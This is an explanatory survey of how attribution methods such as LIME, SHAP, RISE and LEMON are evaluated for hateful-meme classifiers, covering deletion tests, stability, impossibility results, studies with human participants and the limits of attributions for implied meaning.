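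Some training methods seem to help. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) trains a classifier to keep hateful memes apart from similar-looking harmless ones. On 24 confounder memes that the researchers picked by hand, it raised HateCLIPper's accuracy from 66.7% to 83.3%, a difference of only four memes. In 2026, Koushik and colleagues still named benign confounders as a major difficulty for such classifiers.

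The wording of the replacements can also leave clues. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), annotators made most of the hateful memes harmless with text that just described the picture, as in the sentence about skunks. A classifier could learn that plain descriptions are harmless without understanding why the original text was not. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) reports that the winners of a competition based on the dataset exploited a statistical bias in how it was made. One possible bias is that a meme that shares its text with one meme and its picture with another is probably the hateful original. A program could detect this without interpreting any of the three.

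The competition's later test data also included confounders that its makers chose because VisualBERT misclassified them. These confounders make the test harder, but also make VisualBERT look worse relative to models with different weaknesses.

Changing only the image or only the text isn't always enough to reverse a meme's label. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) pairs memes with the small changes that would reverse their labels, and gives a reason for each. For one meme about the "Chinese virus", the change involves replacing "Chinese" with "COVID-19" and removing a stereotyped hat from the person in the picture. The text and the picture each carry part of the hostility, so changing only one might leave the meme hateful.

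Classifying the skunk meme and its two harmless versions correctly would not prove that a classifier combines its inputs in the strict sense. Suppose an additive classifier gives 0.9 to the original and 0.5 to each of the others. With a threshold of 0.6, it gets all three right. The skunk and the compliment about smell each raise the score, but only the two together raise it above the threshold. Hessel and Lee point out that, with one yes-or-no feature in the image and one in the text, additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, including "hateful only if both are present".

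The simplest additive approach, averaging the scores of an image model and a text model, did badly on this dataset. But better additive models are possible, so the possibility remains open for any particular classifier.

One remedy is to compare the scores as well as the verdicts. A fourth meme, pairing the roses with the sentence about skunks, completes the two-by-two set and lets the analyst calculate the interaction term. If the fourth meme gets 0.1, the term is 0 for the additive classifier and 0.8 for one that gives 0.1 to both harmless versions.

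The other remedy is to choose texts so that no additive classifier can classify all four memes correctly. "Love the way you smell today" is unkind over a skunk and pleasant over roses, while "you smell nothing like this" is pleasant over a skunk and unkind over roses. In an additive classifier, the scores of the two unkind memes add up to the same total as the scores of the two pleasant ones, so no threshold can separate them.

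## How attributions are tested for accuracy and stability

The correct attribution scores for a real classifier are unknown, so researchers have to check attributions indirectly. They can mask the highest-scoring units and track the classifier's output, rerun the explanation to see whether it changes, compare it with what people marked as important, or ask people to predict the output from it.

### Deletion and insertion tests

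Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests along with RISE. The deletion test turns pixels black a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the classifier used, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a large area.

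Suppose the skunk meme has four units: the animal, the word "smell", the rest of the line and the background. The classifier outputs 0.9 when the animal and "smell" are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares three possible maps.

| Units, highest score first | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Output during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, "smell", rest, background | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 |
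| animal, background, rest, "smell" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 |
| background, rest, animal, "smell" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 |

Each of the four steps covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. During deletion with the first map, the average outputs over the steps are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area under the curve is a quarter of their sum, or 0.2.

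The first two maps get the same deletion score, although the second puts "smell" last. Once the animal is removed, the output can't fall any further, so the deletion score doesn't depend on where the map ranks "smell". The insertion score does, because the output rises only when both the animal and the word are back. For a classifier that combines picture and text, a low deletion score alone is weak evidence that a map found everything that mattered.

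Both tests use only the order of the scores. A map that gave the animal 0.9 and "smell" 0.01 would do as well as one that gave them 0.4 each, so a good result doesn't confirm how much any unit contributed.

On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, against 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. Grad-CAM, a white-box method that uses the network's gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a plain fill because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, since the shape of a region restored on a plain canvas can itself mislead the classifier, which might classify an oval piece of the picture as a balloon.

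Researchers still use these tests on current models. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies them to vision-language models that generate answers, blurring parts of the image in up to 20 steps. One version perturbs only the image, and another perturbs image patches and question words in a single order. The joint version also checks whether a method ranks patches and words correctly relative to each other, which matters for memes.

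### When the test masks like the explainer

Masked pictures look unnatural, which affects deletion tests as well as explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to a comparison of explanation methods, and attributes the fall in the model's output partly to the pictures' unnatural look and partly to lost information.

What replaces the deleted pixels can also determine which method scores best. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a coefficient and adds up the results. Turning a pixel black changes the output by the coefficient times the brightness, so a test that deletes with black favours maps that rank pixels by this product, as RISE does when it masks with black. If the test adds random noise instead, the expected change depends only on the coefficient, and a map of the gradients does best. Picard,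 Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved both results in *Back to the Baseline*. Since the classifier is the same in both tests, scoring best on one doesn't make a method the better explanation in general.

A deletion test that replaces pixels with black can also miss an error made by an explainer that uses black masks. Black masks barely change the skunk's black fur, so the explainer gives the fur a score near zero. The test therefore deletes the fur last, and the classifier's output changes little. The map passes even if the classifier relies on the fur, whereas a test with grey might expose the error.

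Real networks behave similarly. Picard and colleagues compared over 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 photographs, and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement. The insertion ranking changed much less across 11 replacements, but they do not find this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion scores came from pictures that still looked very unlike the training data. The test may therefore mainly reward maps that quickly restore a natural-looking picture. For most replacements, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the entire picture.

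RISE and its original deletion test both black out pixels, which may partly explain RISE's lead in that test. RISE also scored best in the insertion test, which started from a blurred picture, so the shared use of black is probably not the whole explanation. Repeating the deletion test with several different replacements for the deleted pixels would show whether the lead holds.

### Whether a second run gives the same ranking

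Because the methods sample at random, a second run may rank the units differently. To measure LIME's stability on documents, Telnoff and colleagues averaged Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs. For two runs without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's ranks in the two runs. If two runs on the four-unit meme differ only in swapping the last two units, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the first two units also gives 0.8, although a moderator who looks only at the top unit would then get a different answer.

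The choice of measure can hide instability. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated KernelSHAP runs on tabular data, where each input is a row of named values. On GMSC, a credit dataset, the distance between the scores from different runs was small. But with one common sampling method, the leading feature ranked first in only about 70% of runs, compared with 96–97% on two other datasets.

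SHAP seems more stable than LIME on some tabular data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. LIME can still be stable on some pictures. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten LIME explanations for each of 100 pictures, keeping the superpixels fixed. Agreement on the order of the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W). It was only 0.723 for LIME-G, the variant that fills masked areas with synthesised content, so more natural-looking replacements can make explanations less stable.

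High stability is a sign that the analyst took enough samples, but the scores can still be wrong. For example, a program that gave the top left corner the highest score on every meme would be perfectly stable, even if the classifier ignored that corner.

These measures keep the classifier fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers models retrained with a different random seed. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each trained model, stay the same across retraining and order every feature. The theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset, but a similar problem could arise with single memes. The caption printed on a meme is also given to the classifier as text, so two equally accurate classifiers might rely on different copies of the same words. An attribution map that is accurate for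 one classifier would then be misleading about the other.

### LEMON's comparison on VQA v2

Qin and colleagues compared how LEMON, DIME and MM-SHAP explained the scores that CLIP and LXMERT gave to answers on VQA v2 (also called VQA 2.0). Their deletion score is the area *over* the curve, so higher is better. The first map in the skunk example would get 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Stability is again Spearman's rank correlation between runs.

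| Model | Method | Deletion score (mean ± standard deviation) | Stability | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 ± 2.859 | 0.920 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 ± 2.838 | 0.679 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 ± 2.533 | 0.716 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 ± 0.652 | 0.554 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 ± 0.392 | 0.602 | 5,126 | 20.6 |
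| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 ± 0.483 | 0.688 | 103,622 | 30.7 |

On CLIP, scores vary too much across questions to rank the methods by their means. DIME's mean is 0.18 higher than LEMON's, while each method's scores have a standard deviation of more than 2.5. If LEMON's scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of them are negative, which would mean that removing its top-ranked units tended to raise CLIP's score for the answer. A better comparison would take the difference between two methods on each question and report how much it varies.

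The LXMERT results are more informative. MM-SHAP scores about 0.4 lower than LEMON and DIME, a gap close to the standard deviations, and the 0.039 gap between DIME and LEMON is negligible. There is also reason for some caution about MM-SHAP's lower score, because LEMON and DIME used the same superpixels and masking, while MM-SHAP used its own recommended settings. If the deletion test masked units the way LEMON and DIME do, it may have favoured them.

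LEMON's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer model calls. It made 35 times fewer than MM-SHAP on CLIP and 20 times fewer on LXMERT, and the reduction relative to DIME was even larger. But on CLIP, LEMON took only about a quarter less time than MM-SHAP, so the number of calls is a poor guide to how long a user has to wait.

DIME was the most stable method on CLIP but the least stable on LXMERT, where all three methods scored below 0.7, either narrowly or by a wide margin. Qin and colleagues suggest making LEMON more stable by using more masked inputs and combining the results of repeated runs.

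The study also applies ordinary SHAP and LIME to the picture while keeping the question fixed. On LXMERT, image-only SHAP had a stability of 0.155, so a second run ranked the parts of the picture in an almost unrelated order. Image-only LIME was more stable, at 0.706, which reverses the pattern on tabular data. Too little sampling may be part of the reason. SHAP made about 1,800 calls to explain both inputs of LXMERT, compared with about 401,000 for CLIP, where its image-only stability was 0.623. A single map with a stability of 0.155 is very weak evidence of which part of the picture mattered most, even if the average of many such maps would be accurate.

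### Agreement with people's marks

Another approach is to compare the map with regions people have marked. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. With ResNet-50, RISE had a hit rate of 88.9% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 55.6% on the harder MSCOCO set.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the pointing game but warned against treating it as a test of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, an accurate map highlights the road and misses the box drawn around the car. A map that always highlighted the car would score better but hide the classifier's reliance on the road. Agreement with people therefore supports faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the same cues as people.

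Qin and colleagues used the medical model from the edema example to compare the superpixels LEMON highlighted on chest X-rays with ellipses that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. They kept only findings that the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.7 and that the radiologists had marked with high certainty. This left 24 cases: 11 of an enlarged heart, five of a partly collapsed lung, five of fluid around the lungs and three of edema.

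LEMON's top eight superpixels usually included the marked area along with much of its surroundings. They covered a median of 97% of the marked area, but a median of only 41% of their weight fell inside the ellipses. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the eight had a tenth or more of its area inside an ellipse, though that criterion is easy to meet.

The most convincing measure compares the real ellipse with copies shifted to random positions. The contrast between LEMON's scores inside and outside the ellipse was a median of 2.3 standard deviations above the average for the shifted copies, so the overlap is probably not just chance. For collapsed lungs, the median was only 1.2.

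The test used only 24 X-ray cases, and five per condition are too few to show which conditions LEMON works well for. The sample also left out the classifier's false alarms and missed findings, which are often the predictions that most need an explanation. Qin and colleagues ran no other explainer on these X-rays, so the results don't show whether LEMON agrees with radiologists more closely than LIME or SHAP would.

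### Why scores that add up can still mislead

Tests on examples don't show whether an attribution method is reliable in general. Suppose that two classifiers both output 0.1 when one region of a meme is black and 0.5 at its present brightness. A method whose scores add up to the change from black must give the region 0.4 in both cases. But as the region gets brighter than it is now, the first classifier's output might rise while the second's falls. An analyst therefore can't tell from the score of 0.4 whether making the region slightly brighter would raise or lower the output.

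Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. This is SHAP's efficiency property.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

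The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a range around its present value, with some baseline values outside the immediate neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally satisfy this second assumption.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any attribution score with any behaviour near the input. An analyst who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell whether the model responds to a small change in the feature or ignores it. In the worst case over the allowed models, no rule for deciding between these two possibilities has a better trade-off between correct detections and false alarms than guessing.

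The theorem covers SHAP but not LIME or RISE, which are not complete, though that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME in experiments, and they mention RISE among the methods for which nobody had yet proved when they work.

In the experiments, researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the attribution scores to predict how small changes to a feature would affect the output. SHAP's predictions were close to chance on almost every dataset. LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests used single pixels and small changes in brightness, so they are weaker evidence about masking a whole superpixel.

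Similarly, the theorem does not apply to words or patches that are either present or masked, because they have only two possible values and so violate its first assumption. SHAP can still be ambiguous for them, as the two-unit meme showed, but for a different reason. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a particular SHAP score may well be informative even though completeness and linearity don't guarantee it.

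Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, an analyst can test whether a classifier responds to a watermark by varying the watermark. They calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Testing one specified change, such as removing the watermark, takes only two runs.

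### Whether people can predict the classifier

The theorem concerns an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from the scores. What real readers learn is measured by simulatability tests, in which they predict the classifier's output with the help of an explanation. A proper test also needs a group that sees no explanation, because anyone who knows about skunks might guess, without learning anything from a map, that a classifier will rate the meme as unkind.

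In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations helped 280 online workers predict a visual question answering model's answers. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 pictures, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Workers who saw the model's real answer after each practice guess later predicted its exact answer 51.1% of the time, versus 21.3% for those who got no feedback. Adding attention maps, Grad-CAM maps or the model's confidence levels made no statistically significant difference.

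Later studies have conflicting results. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people's predictions of whether a question-answering model would be right were accurate 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations helped, especially when the system was wrong. None of these results transfers directly to LIME, SHAP or RISE, because attention and Grad-CAM maps come from a model's internals.

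A poor result in a test with people doesn't have to mean that the scores are inaccurate, because people can fail to make use of even a completely faithful explanation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people edit texts and watch how a classifier's predictions and explanations changed. The explanations still didn't help people predict the classifier's output on new texts, even for linear classifiers, which their word coefficients describe exactly.

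*MultiViz* (2022) tested how much different kinds of information help. Three people in each group predicted LXMERT's answers to 20 questions from VQA 2.0.

| What people saw | Correct predictions | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of image parts and words | 55.0% | 0.39 |
| The same, plus interactions between image and text | 65.0% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus what activated the model's internal features in this example | 61.7% | 0.57 |
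| The same, plus other examples that activated those features | 71.7% | 0.61 |
| The same, plus each feature's weight in the prediction | 81.7% | 0.86 |

People who saw only importance scores were wrong almost half the time. Seeing other examples seems to have helped considerably, which fits the finding of Chandrasekaran and colleagues that people learn from a model's past answers. But each percentage comes from only 60 judgements, and the drop from 65.0% to 61.7% is a difference of two judgements. There was also no group without explanations, so the 55.0% doesn't show whether importance scores helped. The extra examples may also have revealed some answers, because the software chose them using the features behind LXMERT's actual answer.

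The gains varied on other tasks. Correct predictions rose from 50.0% with importance scores to 65.0% with everything for a model that classifies films by genre, and from 71.7% to 100% for a sentiment model.

Another study asked people to sort a model's mistakes into failures to recognise something, to connect image and text, or to draw the right conclusion. With MultiViz, participants' confidence on the VQA questions rose from 2.15 to 4.21 out of 5, and agreement between them rose from 0.14 to 0.60. Neither this study nor the DIME study had known correct answers to check people's judgements against.

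The debugging case is firmer evidence because it led to an error that anyone could check in the code. The researchers examined the five internal features most active when LXMERT made mistakes, and three people found that two of these features related to colour. LXMERT was right on only 5.5% of the questions where either its answer or the correct one was "blue". The researchers then read the software and found that a widely used version of LXMERT's image encoder swapped the red and blue channels.

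Patch and word scores would probably not have revealed this bug. According to *MultiViz*, LXMERT often connected the question with the right part of the picture in these cases but still got the colour wrong. An attribution map for such an answer could highlight the right object and the word "color", stay the same across runs, match human annotations and score well on deletion and insertion tests. Someone who had seen enough similar mistakes might use the map to predict LXMERT's wrong answer, but it would not show why a blue object had led the model to answer "orange".

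## What attributions can say about implied meaning

Maps of memes can also fail to show why a region matters. Suppose a meme shows a famous general in uniform, a classifier rates it 0.8 for hostility, and the man gets the highest attribution score of any unit. One classifier might give this rating because it recognises the general, and another because it reacts to uniforms. If masking the man lowers both outputs to 0.1, LIME, SHAP and RISE can give the two classifiers the same map.

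### Same masked outputs, same scores

LIME, SHAP and RISE use only a classifier's output for each set of visible units, which Covert and colleagues call the set function *u*. If two classifiers give the same output for every masked version of a meme, they have the same *u* and must get the same scores.

A method that samples gives two classifiers the same attributions if their outputs match on the versions of the input it runs. For SHAP, the outputs don't have to match. Covert and colleagues list a property, marginalism, by which two classifiers get the same Shapley values if adding any given unit always changes both outputs by the same amount. A classifier that always rated memes 0.1 higher than another would therefore get the same SHAP scores.

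Real classifiers rarely agree exactly, but similar outputs lead to similar scores. If two classifiers' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, a unit's exact Shapley values for them differ by at most 0.02.

Replacing the face or the uniform, on the other hand, separates the two classifiers in the example:

| Version of the meme | Classifier that recognises the general | Classifier that reacts to uniforms |
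|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Man masked | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Another man's face, same uniform | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Same face, ordinary clothes | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Smaller units would also help here, because masking the face alone would lower only the first classifier's output. But a mask hides the face's identity, age and expression together. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* gives the example of an age classifier whose attribution maps for three people all highlight the eyes. An analysis of the network's internal features linked predictions of 3–7 years to large irises and round eyes, and predictions of over 60 to wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose.

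Some properties cover almost the same pixels as the object that has them, as fur does in a photograph of a bear. *Visual-TCAV* reports that ordinary attribution maps did not show how much the fur mattered to the prediction. Dividing the picture more finely would not separate the property from the object.

The analyst has to suspect that the uniform matters before swapping it, whereas masking needs no such guess. A new face may also differ from the old one in age, expression and skin colour, so one swap is rarely enough to show that identity, rather than one of these traits, affected the result.

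What a faithful attribution can show about implied meaning depends on where that meaning comes from. It may come from a combination of visible parts, from knowledge stored in the model, from the circumstances in which the meme was posted, or from something missing from the meme.

### When all the parts are visible

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* describes a meme that puts the word "respect" over a picture of nooses and guillotines. The word is friendly on its own, and the hostility comes from the contrast with the picture.

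Suppose a classifier picks up this contrast and outputs 0.2 for a blank input, 0.1 for the text alone, 0.3 for the picture alone and 0.9 for both. SHAP then attributes 0.25 to the text and 0.45 to the picture. The map marks "respect" as evidence of hate, although the word on its own lowers the output. This correctly describes how the classifier uses the word in this meme, though a moderator might take it for a mistake.

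As with the two-unit meme, an additive classifier could get the same scores, for instance one that had only learned that "respect" is common in hateful memes. The interaction term would distinguish the two classifiers, since it is 0.7 for the first and 0 for the additive one.

Even the interaction term doesn't show how the word and the picture are related. It could be as large for an unironic meme that insults a person by comparing them to an animal as for an ironic one. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* also describes memes whose text and picture agree, such as one with the words "violent" and "kill" over a defiant crowd. A map of that meme is easier to understand because the marked words are hostile by themselves.

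### When the knowledge is in the model

If a classifier has learned that skunks stink, that knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Masking changes the input but not the weights, so a faithful attribution can mark the skunk but can't show what the classifier has learned about skunks.

*Learn Before You Judge* (2026) gives a more serious example, a meme that readers can understand only if they know about the Holocaust and its antisemitic context. A high score for the word "Holocaust" shows that the word affected the classifier's output, but it does not show whether the classifier connects the word with the murder of Jews or has learned only that it often appears in hateful memes.

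An analyst can investigate this with new examples, which provide evidence that masking parts of the original meme cannot. If the classifier also flags a notice giving a Holocaust museum's opening hours, it is probably relying on the word alone. If it doesn't flag the notice but does flag a hateful meme that alludes to the Holocaust without naming it, it has probably learned something about the subject.

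Developers can also write background knowledge out as text. In *Learn Before You Judge*, one AI agent writes one or two search queries for each meme and retrieves material from Wikipedia. A second agent turns the material into questions and answers, including one about how the picture and text create meaning together. If a classifier received this text along with the meme, an analyst could mask the sentence "skunks give off a foul smell" and see whether the output changed. The captions that TRACE adds to memes allow the same test. If developers used the text only for training, the knowledge would again be stored in the weights, and an analyst couldn't test it by masking the input.

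Scores for added knowledge can also mislead. A sentence about skunks might score close to zero because the classifier had already learned the information, just as a caption can seem unimportant when the same words are printed on the picture. A high score can mislead if the choice of facts gives away the answer. This could happen in *Learn Before You Judge*, where the agent that writes the queries sees whether the meme is hateful and whom it attacks.

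### When the context never reached the classifier

Suppose a meme makes fun of how members of a religious group dress. One member sends it to friends as a joke about themselves, and a stranger sends it to another member as harassment. A classifier that receives only the picture and text must give both posts the same output, because its input is identical.

The classifier receives only the meme, so an attribution that leaves out the sender is correct. The classifier may well be wrong about one of the posts, but the fault lies in its input or in the task its designers set. If 70 of 100 posts of this meme were hateful in context and 30 were not, no classifier given only the meme could classify more than 70 correctly. The written explanation "the sender meant to harass the recipient" might be true of the post, but it would be a false account of the classifier's decision.

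Sometimes the input includes part of the context. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier still used the names of frequent posters after they removed the headers from newsgroup messages. They also cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A screenshot of a meme may include a username or a forum's watermark, which an attribution method can score like any other unit.

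Context can also affect a classifier through its training. If hostile accounts often shared a certain picture, the classifier might learn to treat the picture itself as a sign of hate. A faithful map would then highlight the picture and correctly leave out the accounts, because the classifier would give the same output whoever posted the meme.

### When the evidence is something missing

A meme might have the text "all the great scientists of our time" over a group photograph with no women in it. The insult depends on the absence of women. An analyst can mask the men or the word "all", but every masked version still lacks women, so their absence can't receive a score. Adding a woman to the photograph would directly test whether their absence matters to the classifier.

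In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied how image classifiers use the absence of concepts. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. They trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its weights showed that green lowered the output for "no green pixel". But when they explained that output with integrated gradients, the map marked only the red and blue pixels that were present, not the absence of green, which was the only real difference between the classes.

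Masking methods have the same problem. Suppose a classifier rates every meme 0.9 for friendliness unless it contains a skunk, in which case it gives 0.1. Every masked version of the meme with roses gets 0.9, so LIME and SHAP give every unit a score of zero, and RISE gives the same score everywhere apart from sampling noise. These results are accurate, since nothing in the meme affects the output, but a reader would not learn from them that the classifier reacts to skunks.

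Hesse and colleagues address this by explaining the same output on inputs from other classes. On the meme with the skunk, SHAP gives the animal a score of −0.8 for friendliness, which reveals the rule. This works only if the analyst's examples include the missing thing and the display shows negative scores, which LIME's image maps often leave out.

Absences also affect larger image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer of ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with one chosen to suppress the channel. For example, a channel that responded to Border Collies was less active when features of another breed, the Leonberger, were visible. Because the researchers chose patches that suppress the channel, the experiment shows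 that this suppression occurs but not how often it determines a prediction.

Another of their experiments shows how a classifier can still rely on the absence of a feature after its developers think they have removed a shortcut. In the training pictures, a colourful patch appeared with every harmless skin lesion but with no malignant ones. The researchers trained a network not to use the patch as evidence for "harmless". It then recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, so it was still treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer.

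When training also discouraged the network from using the patch's absence, the 17% rose to 43%. Hesse and colleagues regard the bias as removed, because accuracy on pictures without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data. But the gap between 88% and 43% suggests that the patch still had a considerable effect. A meme classifier could learn a similar shortcut if most of its harmless training memes had a stock-photo watermark. No attribution map of a hateful meme without the watermark could mark the missing watermark.

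### What a meme takes for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without stating. "He has stopped lying", for example, presupposes that he used to lie. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* argues that hateful memes presuppose a judgement about who is good and who is bad. It draws on a philosophical account by Marques, in which hate speech takes for granted that hostile feelings towards a group are appropriate.

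The paper's main example shows a white police officer shaking hands with a Black child, with the text "good guy police officer, capturing them young". The text presents the officer as good, while "them" places the child in a group that deserves to be captured. "Capturing" also misdescribes a friendly handshake. The meme doesn't state the stereotype that Black people are criminals, but readers need to know it to understand the meme.

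This meme combines visible contrast with background knowledge. If a classifier understood it as people do, a faithful attribution might give high scores to "capturing", "them", the officer and the child, but it would have no score for the stereotype. Masking the child would remove his race, his age and half of the handshake at once, so the child's score couldn't show which of these mattered.

The paper suggests more informative comparisons. If the child were white or the officer were Black, the two would still be on opposite sides, but the researchers expect that people would find the meme less hateful. They did not test this judgement about readers on a classifier. An analyst could do so with versions of the meme that show all four combinations of a Black or white officer and a Black or white child.

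Suppose the output fell when the child was white but stayed the same when the officer was Black. The classifier would be reacting to the child's race regardless of the officer's, and a moderation system that used it might also flag harmless pictures of Black children. A classifier that responded to the pairing of a white officer with a Black child could have the same attribution map for the original meme.

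According to *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, a hateful meme must make a false claim as well as contain a presupposition. The paper treats the same text as harmless over a picture where it seems to express approval of police action against young offenders. That judgment is disputable because "them" could still refer to a whole group. The paper also describes a meme that calls a volcanic eruption "baked potatoes", which makes a false claim without attacking anyone.

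The researchers built a classifier, SHIELD, with a module meant to capture presuppositions. Adding the module to a simpler version raised the AUC from 60.61% to 71.74% on memes about US politics, but only from 86.68% to 87.26% on Facebook's Hateful Memes. The module multiplies processed versions of the image and text vectors. The gains show that this calculation helped, but not that the module represents who is good and who is bad. Its name is no better evidence of what it has learned than a highlighted region on an attribution map.

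### Should an attribution name the concept?

Three papers by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna and their co-authors criticise attributions for missing implied meaning. *SEMANTIFY* (Bandyopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues) describes an offensive meme for which integrated gradients selected the words "Mexican", "Child" and "Good". It calls these words irrelevant to the meme's hidden meaning, racism, and objects that they have no common theme. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* (Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal, 2024) argues that attribution methods can't identify implicit context because it is missing from the input. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) adds that attributions are low-level, are not in natural language, and often fail to capture what caused a prediction.

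The point about missing context is correct, and it applies to LIME, SHAP and RISE as much as to integrated gradients. But attribution methods were designed to locate evidence in the input, not to name concepts. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as showing how parts of the input relate to the prediction, and they expect people to judge the result using their own knowledge of the subject. By this standard, "Mexican" is a useful answer if the classifier really reacted to that word, because developers can then see that the classifier may also flag harmless posts about Mexican people. They couldn't see this from the word "racism", even though it describes the meme better.

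This defence has a drawback. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that heat maps show which parts of an input influence a model's output, but not what the model detects there. A moderator who has to tell a user why a post was removed needs to know what the model detected, and "the classifier reacted to 'Mexican' and 'Child'" is not an adequate reason.

The objection about causes is weaker for methods that mask the input. Masking a word and recording the new output is an experiment on the classifier, so the masking causes any change in the output. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* measures the effect of a concept in much the same way. It gives a modified classifier a set of concepts as additional input, removes one and records the change in the predicted probability. LIME with a very narrow kernel does this for words and patches, but it keeps the sign of the change, while *Seeing Through VisualBERT*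 uses only the size.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that methods such as integrated gradients would give the same results as its causal measure under certain conditions. These conditions include explaining each concept separately and using a vector of zeros as its baseline. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an analyst can remove. An ordinary meme classifier has no separate input for "racism", so an analyst would first have to build one or find the concept among the network's internal features.

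### What a marked word tells someone who gets the joke

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can use their own knowledge to interpret a map. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in the snow and no husky was. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. Everyone saw the explanations second, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

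The students already knew that snow is not part of a wolf, so they only needed a map that could show them the classifier was using it. Similarly, someone who understands the skunk meme doesn't need a map to explain the joke. If the highest scores are on the watermark and the word "today", this person can see that the classifier based its prediction on the wrong parts. If the highest scores are on the skunk and the word "smell", the classifier used the right parts but may not have captured their meaning.

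A marked word can also help someone who doesn't get the reference. Neo-Nazis use 88 as code for "Heil Hitler", and a moderator who didn't know this might overlook the number in a meme about football shirts. If "88" had a high score, the moderator would at least know what to look up.

People sometimes misread attribution maps, even when the question is only about location. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports a user study in which participants judged whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. With integrated gradients, they recognised the border's influence in 53.7% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 49.7% of the others, about as well as guessing. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and SHAP's results fell between those two. Explanations that combined maps with example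 images of the relevant features did best, at 89.1% and 72.6%.

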